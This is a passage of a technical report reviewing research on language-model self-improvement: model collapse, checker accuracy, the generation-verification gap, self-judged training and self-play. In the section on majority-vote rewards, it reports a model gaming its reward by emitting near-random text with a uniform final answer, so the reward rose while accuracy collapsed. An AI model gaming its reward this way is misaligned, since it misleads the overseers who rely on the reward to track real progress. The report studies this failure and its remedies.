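| 7B, empty | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
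| 13B, empty | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

No average improved in any round, but the declines are small, at most 2.2 points after three rounds. An apparent second run of the 7B model's first round with empty prompts scored 59.7 instead of 59.5, so a difference of 0.2 means little. The steady downward trend in all six rows is better evidence than any single figure. With empty prompts, the 7B model's largest drop was on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 29.0 to 26.0. This would fit the idea that models lose rare facts first, but the 13B model lost more on a reading test.

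Perplexity on the original training text had also risen by the third round in every case. The 13B model with empty prompts seemed to improve in the first round, with perplexity falling from 9.61 to 9.32, but in a separate comparison in the same paper it rose slightly in that round, from 10.50 to 10.60.

Filtering by perplexity didn't produce a gain either. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three times as much text, sorted it by how predictable it was to the model, and trained on one third at a time. The most predictable third gave an average of 59.8, the middle third 59.9 and the least predictable third 59.5. The best of these only matched the starting score. They tried this for one round, and only on the smaller model.

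To test whether the training procedure was at fault, the researchers also trained both models on a billion tokens of real text. Text from the collection that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of training raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3. Text from the original collection left the 13B model at 65.1, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. The 7B model reached 66.3 on text from the original collection, which is hard to believe. About half of that jump comes from a reading test score that rose from 40.7 to 59.8, and the paper doesn't explain it. Without the 66.3 result, real text still does better than the models' own text, but by only about one point.

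The generated text seemed worse than the original training text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, preferred the original to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. A measure of variety, based on how similar the passages were to each other, had no consistent relationship with the benchmark scores. So the loss of variety that is central to the theory may not be what lowered the scores here.

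Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on pipelines designed by people, which bring in "external intelligence". They infer this from the failure of the simple method. They didn't test it by removing the human-designed parts of a more elaborate, successful pipeline to see whether the gains disappeared.

### Why some losses are much larger

Programming models can lose far more. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four of them on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs per round. They scored the models on a stricter version of the programming test that OpenAI built for Codex. Without any filtering, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 37.2% to 4.3%. Code Llama, with 7 billion, held up best but still fell from 28.7% to 13.4%. Keeping only programs that compiled, which can still do the wrong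 thing, left Qwen2.5-Coder at 9.8%.

The experiment by Sumit and colleagues suggests that the details of training matter. For five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its answers. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident, including when it was wrong. Accuracy on the fifth of its answers that it was most sure of fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The entropy of its generated answers, which measures how varied its word choices were, fell by 60%.

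Sumit and colleagues traced most of this narrowing to training on every answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that stops the model from choosing its least likely next tokens. When they removed both, the entropy stayed level, as the cancellation argument predicts, though they ran that version only once. Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on each set of 5,000 programs, so their models probably saw the same programs many times. That repetition could explain part of the larger decline, but nobody has tested this on those models.

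### What plain retraining offers a recipient

The OLMo-2 study is the closest match for a recipient that holds the served model's weights. Each round took less than two days on a single machine with eight chips, and the resulting model was slightly worse. Nakamura and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently, but the cancellation argument applies at any size and gives no reason to expect a gain. Plain retraining on a served model's text therefore doesn't raise that model above even its ordinary single-attempt performance.

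Training on unfiltered output could also reduce the range of problems the model can solve, because filtered sampling depends on rare successes and, in theory, rare outputs disappear first. A recipient that trained on unfiltered text before it had a checker might find fewer correct answers later.

A recipient that trains its own, weaker base model on the served model's output is in a better position, because the served model doesn't change as the recipient trains. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the data come from a stable source. The recipient's model can therefore improve by imitation without errors building up from round to round, though only towards the served model's level.

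To improve further, a model needs information from outside its own output, and a checker can supply it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple statistical model that an outside checker can prevent collapse and produce gains, at least for a while.

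## What mathematics says about filtered data

Real checkers make mistakes, and these do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model succeeds one time in ten, 1,000 attempts at a problem produce about 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. About 45 of the wrong answers pass, so 69% of the training set is correct. If the model succeeds one time in 1,000, 1,000 attempts produce about one right answer and 999 wrong ones. About 50 of the wrong answers pass, so only 2% of the training set is correct.

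In general, let *a* be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The correct share of the training set is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For a checker that accepts every right answer (*a* = 1), this gives:

| Success rate per attempt (*p*) | Accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% correct | 99% | 99.9% |
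| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A weak checker is therefore good enough for problems the model often solves, but not for those it rarely solves, where training on correct solutions would improve it most.

A training set that is 2% correct is still about 20 times better than the model's ordinary output on that problem. Repeating the cycle would improve on this if the checker made fresh, random mistakes every time. If each new model also reproduced the mix of answers in its training set, the success rate would rise from 0.1% to 2%, then to 29%, 89% and 99%. But a test suite that misses a particular bug will miss it in every round, so wrong programs with that bug would keep passing and the success rate would stay at 2%.

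### When right answers outnumber wrong ones

A training set can contain many mistakes and still produce a good model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple classification task in *Beyond Model Collapse*. The items form two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. A model labels the items, getting a share *p* right and a share *e* = 1 − *p* wrong. A checker decides separately for each label whether to keep it. A new classifier then trains only on the labels the checker kept, and divides the classes with a flat boundary.

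As the number of examples grows without limit, the result depends on whether *e* is above or below a threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + *b*/*a*)

The new classifier matches the best possible one below the threshold and gets every label backwards above it. Without filtering, *a* equals *b* and the threshold is 50%. With the 5% checker, the threshold is 95%, so a model that mislabels 90% of items would still supply good enough data, but one that mislabels 99.9% would not.

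The proof compares how many right and wrong labels pass the filter. In a very large sample, the ratio of right to wrong labels that pass is (1 − *e*)*a* to *eb*. The classifier learns whichever kind is in the majority, so the threshold is the point where the two amounts are equal.

Language models probably don't switch so sharply. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, but wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ, so the right answer can be the most common one even if most answers are wrong. Real training sets are also finite. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that one weak checker gave better results with about 10,000 examples than with more.

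The formula also explains why a more accurate model can be a worse checker. Imagine 100 yes/no questions, of which a model gets 20 wrong, and a second model that acts as checker by keeping every answer that matches its own:

- Checker A gets only 10 questions wrong, but all of them are among the 20 that the first model got wrong. It keeps 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones.
- Checker B gets 15 questions wrong, all of them among those the first model got right. It keeps 65 right answers and no wrong ones.

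Checker B is less accurate but produces a perfectly clean training set.

In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, the model that wrote better summaries was worse at selecting them for training. They had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, summarize news articles, then made two selections: the summaries most predictable to Llama-2 and those most predictable to its successor, Llama-3. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its selection was about as useful for training as a random one. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a model better than the original. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 favored examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama-3 was a poor match for text written by a different model. The process also gave Llama-2 some outside information, because the selection drew on eight times as many articles as its earlier training on summaries.

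Before training anything, a recipient can compare candidate checkers by having experts mark a sample of answers and using their marks to estimate *a* and *b* for each checker.

### How little outside help is enough

Filtering can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, studied how much correct data from outside would be enough to fix this. They borrowed from boosting, a classic technique that builds an accurate classifier out of many that are barely better than guessing, by concentrating each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In their version, the learner is powerful and the data are poor. They make three assumptions:

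- Training reproduces exactly the mix of answers that the training set contains for each problem.
- A checker judges the model's own answers without error.
- An outside source, such as a group of human experts, can answer any set of problems, and at least a share *β* of its answers are right. Nobody has to know which ones.

In each round, the model makes *k* attempts at every problem, and the checker keeps a correct answer if there is one. The outside source answers the remaining problems. Its answers enter the training set unchecked, with a small total weight *α*, and the model retrains on everything collected so far.

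Let *ε* be the error rate that the developer is willing to accept and *N* the number of problems. The theorem guarantees an average success rate of at least 1 − *ε* after *T* rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/*T*, provided that

*T* ≥ ln(2/*ε*)/*β* + 2*α*/(*βε*) + 1

*k* ≥ (2 ln *T* + ln *N*)/*β*

For example, suppose only 5% of the outside answers are right, the target error is 10%, *α* is also 0.1 and there are 10,000 problems. About 100 rounds with 370 attempts per problem would be enough.

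In the proof, the outside source solves at least a share *β* of the remaining problems in each round, so the unsolved share shrinks exponentially. The small weight *α* keeps old wrong answers from accumulating and outweighing a new right one. Once a right answer arrives, the retrained model gives it with probability at least *β*. Some of the next *k* attempts will then almost certainly repeat it, and the checker adds it to the training set as a confirmed answer. If *α* or *β* is zero, a model that starts wrong on every problem cannot learn the right answers.

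The assumption about *β* is stronger than it looks, because it must hold for whatever problems remain. Experts would probably solve the easy ones first and then succeed less and less often. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an improving model could help the experts by giving them nearly correct answers to repair. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set, so a model that had memorized 10,000 answers would satisfy it.

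On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, five rounds of ordinary filtering raised the score on new GSM8K problems from 21.9% to 37.1%, and the full method raised it to 44.6%. The "outside source" in this test was the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the failed problems. The correct attempts were selected using an answer key. On a programming test with only 374 training problems, the full method had no clear advantage on new problems.

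A recipient with an answer key and plenty of computing power could repeat this experiment. The theorem's near-perfect results are harder to achieve, because for problems that only the withheld frontier models can solve, the recipient may have no outside source that is right even 1% of the time.

### Where a biased checker leads

Amin and colleagues assume a perfect checker, whereas Yi and colleagues analyse one with a consistent bias. Their model is a linear formula that predicts a number from several inputs, with coefficients that must be estimated. In each round, the current estimate generates new data, the checker accepts or rejects each point, and the accepted points produce the next estimate. The checker has its own coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a point if it is close enough to the prediction they give.

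An estimate from limited data contains random error. Rejecting points far from the checker's predictions reduces that error but also pulls the estimate towards the checker's bias. One round of filtering improves the estimate if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias and enough data pass the filter.

Over many rounds, the estimate moves to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct. After *k* rounds, its expected squared distance from θ_c is at most

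*ρ*^(2*k*) × (the starting value) + sampling noise

where *ρ* is a number below 1. The noise disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The proof shows that each round of filtering moves the estimate closer to θ_c on average. Unfiltered retraining has no such pull. A stricter checker speeds up the approach but doesn't change the endpoint.

Filtering with a biased checker can produce an early gain that later reverses. Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 8, the checker's value is 11, and each round halves the distance to the checker's value. The estimate rises from 8 to 9.5, 10.25 and 10.63, and then approaches 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then grows toward 1. The final result is still better than the first estimate, but the recipient would have done best to stop after the second round.

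Yi and colleagues also tried this with a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 filtered rounds, it scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the checker had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, and that training supplied the missing information. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

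The theorem requires a single true set of coefficients, and the researchers note that natural language may have no single true model. If language models still behave as the theorem predicts, a recipient that uses the served model to filter its own weaker model's output would end up with a model near the served model's standard of judgment. That standard could be higher than the quality of the served model's ordinary answers, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

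### Defining the generation-verification gap

The *generation-verification gap* measures how much a model's answers improve when somebody uses judgments to choose among them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a model *f* that writes answers and a model *g* that scores them. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of *f*'s answers, such as the share that are correct. Let *f*[*g*] stand for the same answers after reweighting by *g*'s scores, for example by dropping every answer with a low score. Then

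gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

If *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap shows what the model can gain from its own judgment. For one problem and a checker that simply accepts or rejects, it equals

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The gap is positive only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones and the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For the 5% checker, the gap is 59 percentage points at *p* = 0.1 and less than 2 points at *p* = 0.001.

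A model that is already 99% correct can gain at most one percentage point, however good the checker is. The paper therefore also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem.

The gap measures the gain from choosing among existing answers, which training must then transfer to the model's weights. If training loses at most *η* of quality, the new model improves by at least gap − *η*. The improvement can be larger because the gap leaves out any gains from generalization. Some extra gains are less interesting, as when a model only learns to put its answer in the format that the test requires.

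### Sharpening

Processing a model's output can't create information that the model lacks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model could still gain from its own judgment. Calculating how probable a model considers a given answer takes little computation, but finding its most probable answer among all possible texts can be impractically slow. Training can do that search in advance and store the results in the weights. The researchers call this *sharpening*, or shifting a model's probability towards the answers that it scores highest itself.

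Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and each of 70 different wrong answers 1% of the time. Its most probable answer is right, so perfect sharpening would raise its success rate from 30% to 100%. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, perfect sharpening would reduce its success rate to zero.

The main theorems use the probability of an answer as its score, and they measure cost by the number of answers that a method has to draw. The cost depends on how often the model gives its own best answer *y*\*:

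*C* = the average over problems of 1/π(*y*\*)

If the best answer has a probability of 1% on every problem, *C* is 100. For the hardest families of models, any method that only draws answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to *C*/*ε*², where *ε* is now the share of problems on which it may fail. Filtered fine-tuning, which draws many answers and trains on the most probable one, comes close to this minimum. Intuitively, the minimum grows with *C* because a method can't choose an answer it hasn't drawn, and an answer with a probability of 1% takes about 100 draws to appear.

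Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes sharpen a model with far fewer samples, if what it learns from some answers applies to others. But the target is still the answer that the original model scores highest, so the final result may be no better.

Sharpening also helps only if high-scoring answers tend to be right. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) and had it propose 50 answers to each problem. At least one answer was within 1% of the truth for 60% of the problems. The answer with the highest probability under the model was that close for only 19%, slightly fewer than when the model produced a single answer. An outside checker could have tripled the model's accuracy by picking the best of the 50 answers.

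### A ceiling for self-judged training

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how quickly this kind of training progresses and where it stops. They follow two quantities. *S* is the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, and *V* is its uncertainty about the answer it selects as the best of several. Lower values are better, and *V* starts below *S*. The central assumption is that the difference between them drives all progress. In a simplified form,

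d*S*/d*t* = −*s*(*S* − *V*)

d*V*/d*t* = −*v*(*S* − *V*)

where *s* is larger than *v*, because answering improves faster than judging. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference shrinks exponentially, and progress stops once it is gone. If the starting values are *S*₀ and *V*₀, the final level is

(*sV*₀ − *vS*₀) / (*s* − *v*)

For example, if *S* starts at 10, *V* starts at 8 and *s* is twice *v*, then *S* and *V* both end at 6. If judging doesn't improve, *S* stops at 8, where *V* started. In the full version, progress can stop while *S* and *V* still differ.

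These assumptions directly imply a ceiling, so the theory doesn't independently prove that one exists. Sun and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics, because they think the equations can't currently be derived from the workings of a neural network. The resulting curves account for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds of training Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, though other curves that level off might fit equally well. *S* and *V* measure confidence, and the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues showed that training can make a model more confident in wrong answers. Still, the prediction agrees with tests in *Mind the Gap*, where the gap almost vanished after two or three rounds.

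Outside data can raise the limit on what self-training achieves. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-training alone, this raised accuracy on one set of mathematics training problems by about one point for Phi-4-mini and three points for a small Llama model. On an easier set, it left Phi-4-mini's accuracy almost unchanged and slightly lowered the Llama model's. The timing of the outside answers made little difference. A recipient with its own weaker model could use the served model's answers in the same way, but could expect little benefit on tasks where the served model isn't clearly better.

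### Growth without a ceiling

The result can be very different if a model has an exact checker and a steady supply of new problems. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that the number of theorems a model can prove may then grow exponentially. They treat all possible theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems of similar difficulty. A model counts as able to prove a theorem if its success rate is at least *q*, and for any model of the kind being trained, the chances of proving two linked theorems differ by at most *q*/2.

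The training loop starts from theorems with known proofs. A "conjecturer" picks a theorem from the current collection and moves to a random neighbor. The prover attempts this new theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies the result. Proved theorems form the next training set. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability *q*, it succeeds on the theorem's neighbors with probability at least *q*/2, so training never depends on a one-in-1,000 success. Once training raises the success rate on those neighbors to *q*, the prover succeeds on their neighbors with probability at least *q*/2. By repeating this process, the model can eventually prove theorems that it could not have proved at the start.

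Exponential growth requires the network to be infinite and well connected. For any finite group of theorems, count the links of each member and add them up. At least a fraction 1/*κ* of this total must be links that lead out of the group, where *κ* is a fixed number. If training fails on at most a share *ε* of the theorems in each round, the guaranteed number of provable theorems grows per round by a factor of

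((1 − *ε*) / (1 − 1/(2*κ*²)))²

This is above 1 if *ε* is less than 1/(2*κ*²). For example, if every theorem has four neighbors in an endlessly branching tree, *κ* can be 2. With a 5% failure rate, the guaranteed number grows by 18% per round, or about fivefold in ten rounds.

The proof tracks how widely the conjecturer's random steps spread over the network of theorems. In a well-connected network, each step widens the spread, while discarding failures narrows it by a limited amount. If the widening is stronger than the narrowing, the training set covers more and more theorems, and the prover learns most of them.

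A long chain of theorems doesn't meet the connectivity condition, because only two links lead out of any stretch of it. Chen and Li illustrate their network with a family of problems about discrete logarithms, a calculation used in cryptography. These problems satisfy the assumptions about similar neighbors, but they form a closed loop and so don't satisfy the one about connectivity. Chen and Li assume, without measuring it, that mathematics as a whole is well connected.

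The exponential growth doesn't contradict the ceiling that Sun and colleagues predict, because their model judges its own answers to a fixed set of problems, while Chen and Li's prover gets exact verdicts on new problems in every round.

A recipient that holds the served model's weights could meet several of Chen and Li's conditions in formal mathematics. Lean provides the exact checker, and the recipient can start from theorems that the served model already proves. Finding suitable neighbors is harder, because the recipient needs a reliable way to write new theorems that differ only slightly in difficulty. Training also has to keep working as the collection grows, and it may not if the model's size is fixed.

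Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the number of results, not their importance. Chen and Li warn that the growing collection could be mostly trivial variations, such as ever longer arithmetic problems, and note that existing systems tend to produce needlessly complicated statements. They propose a way to choose more varied theorems, but the guarantee of exponential growth doesn't require variety. A recipient could therefore prove millions of new theorems and still be no closer to the withheld frontier models on the problems mathematicians care about.

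## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

Proof checkers can verify only a small part of what a government or company wants from a model. For other tasks, a recipient may have plenty of questions but no answer key or test suite, which leaves the model itself as the only checker.

### Knights and knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on correct ones in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder. The models were Google's open Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights.

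The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then, under a different prompt, judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favorable and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavorable. The researchers dropped the rest, then trained the model to make the answers counted as right more likely and those counted as wrong less likely. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the test included puzzles with up to eight.

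They also tried three more elaborate methods. In "revision", the model criticized its answers and rewrote them. In "three rounds", it repeated the whole cycle. In "two stages", it started with the easy puzzles, then moved on to those with four or five people. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in a single attempt.

| Model and training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
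| 1B, before training | 20.9 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| 1B, own verdicts | 23.8 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 1B, true labels | 32.6 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 4B, before training | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| 4B, own verdicts | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| 4B, own verdicts, revision | 75.8 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| 4B, own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| 4B, own verdicts, two stages | 76.2 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| 4B, true labels | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
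| 4B, true labels, two stages | 84.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
| 12B, before training | 77.7 | 24.4 | 47.5 |
| 12B, own verdicts | 84.8 | 26.2 | 51.1 |
| 12B, own verdicts, revision | 84.8 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| 12B, true labels | 86.8 | 27.0 | 53.6 |

Qi and colleagues compare all the 4B model's scores from self-judged training with 53.3%, its score after two stages of training with true labels. Comparing equal amounts of training is fairer. After one round, the model scored 40.7% with its own verdicts and 46.6% with true labels. After two stages, it scored 44.8% and 53.3%, respectively. In both comparisons, self-judged training produced about 62% of the gain from true labels. The best self-judged method produced 87% of the true-label gain for the 12B model and 13% for the 1B model.

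The 12B model's near-match was limited to training on the easy puzzles. True labels gave the 4B model almost seven more points in the second stage, but the researchers don't report a second stage for the 12B model.

The 4B model doubled its score on puzzles with six to eight people without training on any that large, but training with true labels raised the score considerably more. The 1B model solved almost none of these puzzles even after training with true labels, so a better judge would not have helped it. Its overall gain is also doubtful, because three of the four thresholds the researchers tried for accepting an answer left the model worse than before. A recipient without labels would not have known which threshold to choose.

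Factors other than model size also matter. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 17.3% to 19.4% using its own verdicts, compared with 30.6% using true labels.

The quality of the verdicts explains much of this. The researchers gave each judge 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. The 1B model accepted 16 and 15, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. At the 4B model's acceptance rates, filtering its answers to easy puzzles would raise the share that are correct from 62% to about 67%. If it judged the largest puzzles equally well, filtering would raise that share only from 10% to 12%. Training also improved the 4B judge, which then accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones.

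Over three rounds, the 4B model's single-attempt score rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The 32-attempt measure is weak for these puzzles because random guessing would score about 60%. But the pattern was the same on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that are much harder to guess. After three rounds of training on unlabelled mathematics and science questions, the single-attempt score rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the 32-attempt score rose from 93.8% to 94.0%.

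### Which models can judge themselves

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap directly. They had base models write 128 answers to each mathematics problem, judge each answer once, and keep the ones they rated highest. For the smallest models, and for the older Llama-2 7B, nearly every way of judging gave a gap of zero or less. One exception was Qwen-2 with half a billion weights, which gained 3.4 points when its answers were rated by the probability it gave to the word "Correct".

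For some ways of judging, such as reasoning in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the largest gain possible) grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap (the gain itself) showed no such trend. When an answer had to pass three kinds of judgment, the gain was 7.6 points for Qwen-2 1.5B and 3.7 points for the 72B version, probably because the larger model had fewer mistakes left to remove.

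The contrast was sharper on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The 72B model solved 8.8% of them, and using its own verdicts to choose among its answers added 17 points. The 7B model solved 2.1% and gained nothing from this method. Checking a finished sudoku takes only a few simple comparisons, but the smaller models couldn't do it reliably.

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was a larger model. It shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, because that model's mistakes were harder to spot.

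A larger served model may therefore help a recipient more than its test scores suggest. It gives better answers and needs less outside help to improve on them. A recipient with its own smaller base model could also use the served model to judge the smaller model's answers. An agreement that rates served models only by their single-attempt scores would miss both uses.

However, the gap closed about equally fast in models from 7B to 72B, so the improvement didn't last longer in larger models. Song and colleagues also found that pass@k fell when *k* was large, which suggests that the judges were rejecting rare but correct answers. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends to a served model that a state would want.

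### Why a model's own mistakes survive its judgment

Suppose a model applies a mistaken rule in 60% of its attempts at some kind of problem and the correct rule in the other 40%. An outside checker would reject most of the mistaken answers. But if the model is also the judge, it may use the same rules when judging. It would then accept 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, and the wrong share of the training set would be

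0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%

If each new model answers and judges in these proportions, the wrong share rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the one after. Had the model started with the correct rule in 60% of attempts, the same process would have made it 96% accurate. Like sharpening, this kind of judging reinforces whichever answer the model already gives more often. If the model is usually right, its average score rises, even though it repeats its mistakes more consistently on the remaining problems.

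Real judges can do better than this when they check an answer by a different method from the one used to produce it. A model that makes an error in solving an equation can still detect it by substituting the answer back in. Judging comes closer to the example as it relies more on the same knowledge and habits as answering.

### Majority vote as the reward

A majority vote can replace the model's judgment of its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without an answer key. The model wrote 32 answers to each math problem and earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the most common one.

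Training the model on its own judgments initially raised its average score on three sets of competition problems, to roughly double at the peak. On two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as with true labels. On the third and hardest, with 17,398 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the score eventually reached with true labels. The score then collapsed, while training with true labels continued to bring gradual gains.

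The reward suddenly jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always agree with the majority, so this earned the highest possible reward. A recipient that monitored only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

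- Holding back 1% of the hardest training set with true answers, about 174 problems, was enough to show when to stop.
- Taking the majority answers once from the starting model, and never updating them, kept training stable and gave similar scores.
- Training on only the third of the problems where the votes agreed most delayed the collapse, with results comparable to true labels on the full set.

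The last two methods need no labels, but when the majority answers are fixed, the starting model's mistakes stay in the training data. Almost any recipient could easily write and solve 174 test problems, so having no labels at all is partly a choice.

### Problems the model writes itself

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero, a self-play system in which a Challenger writes problems for a Solver. The problems have no answer key, so the Solver answers each one several times and trains on the majority answer. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers agree, which is supposed to mean that the problem is hard but solvable.

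With Qwen3-4B as the base model, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five. The larger Qwen3-8B kept more of its gain, rising from 49.2% to 54.7% and then falling to 53.1%.

Many of R-Zero's problems had no valid answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to assess 200 problems from each round. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only problems on which between 30% and 80% of the answers agree, and in the fifth round 27.6% of those were valid. A badly posed problem tends to split the Solver's answers, so by this measure it looks like a problem of ideal difficulty. The paper compared training on matched sets of original and repaired problems and concluded that the invalid ones contributed to the Solver's decline.

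Li and colleagues also blame repetition. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, but the Challenger can still reuse problems from earlier rounds or restate a problem with different objects. GPT-4o judged 84% of the fifth-round problems to be repeats. Their system, R-Diverse, stores past problems and penalizes new ones that need the same solution method. Its score rose to 52.6% after five rounds with the 4B model and to 56.5% with the 8B model.

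R-Diverse uses two outside models to translate problems into code and compare them, so it isn't entirely self-contained. The 4B model still scored 50.5% without this comparison, so most of the gain doesn't depend on it. However, the Solver still trains on majority answers, and five rounds are too few to show whether R-Diverse prevents the decline or only delays it. *MM-Zero* (2026) also reports no early decline, in models that handle images as well as text. An 8B model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and the average reached 56.6% after five.

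### Stricter self-checking

More careful judging can make a single round more productive. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training and gave them unlabelled questions in mathematics, science and programming. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each solution through three checks:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone, then compared its guess with the real question.
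2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the final answer was correct.

Each check was repeated five times, and a single unfavorable verdict was enough to reject the solution. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that passed.

The 4B model's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another competition, HMMT. The AIME has only 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems. The 4B model's average gain over two tests in each subject was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests. The 8B model gained between 2.7 and 5.0 points, and the 0.6B model between 2.1 and 4.4.

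The checks made a difference. Simply asking five times whether each solution was correct gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics instead of 8.4, though it also produced only a third as many verdicts per solution. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions left the 4B model worse than before. The experiment still needed some labels, since Lee and Liang used problems with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

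They also tried the checks without training, by having the original 4B model write and check up to eight solutions for every test problem. This gave 68.0% on the AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, almost the same as the trained model, but took up to 168 model calls per problem instead of one. A text-only recipient could therefore get most of this benefit without weights to train, if it could run that many calls. For a recipient with the weights, the training mainly reduced the number of calls needed to get the better answers.

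### A judge trained on reference solutions

A model can find mistakes in an answer more easily by comparing it with a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used this to train a better judge. One copy of Qwen3-8B used a reference solution to criticize an attempted answer, and another copy learned to produce the same criticism without the reference.

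The researchers tested the judge on new problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, including some it had never solved. The model wrote an answer, received criticism and revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On the never-solved mathematics problems, it ended with 5.5% correct, about twice the score with an untrained judge. On the never-solved science problems, the trained judge raised the score from 1.5% to 21.0%, compared with 2.1% for an untrained judge.

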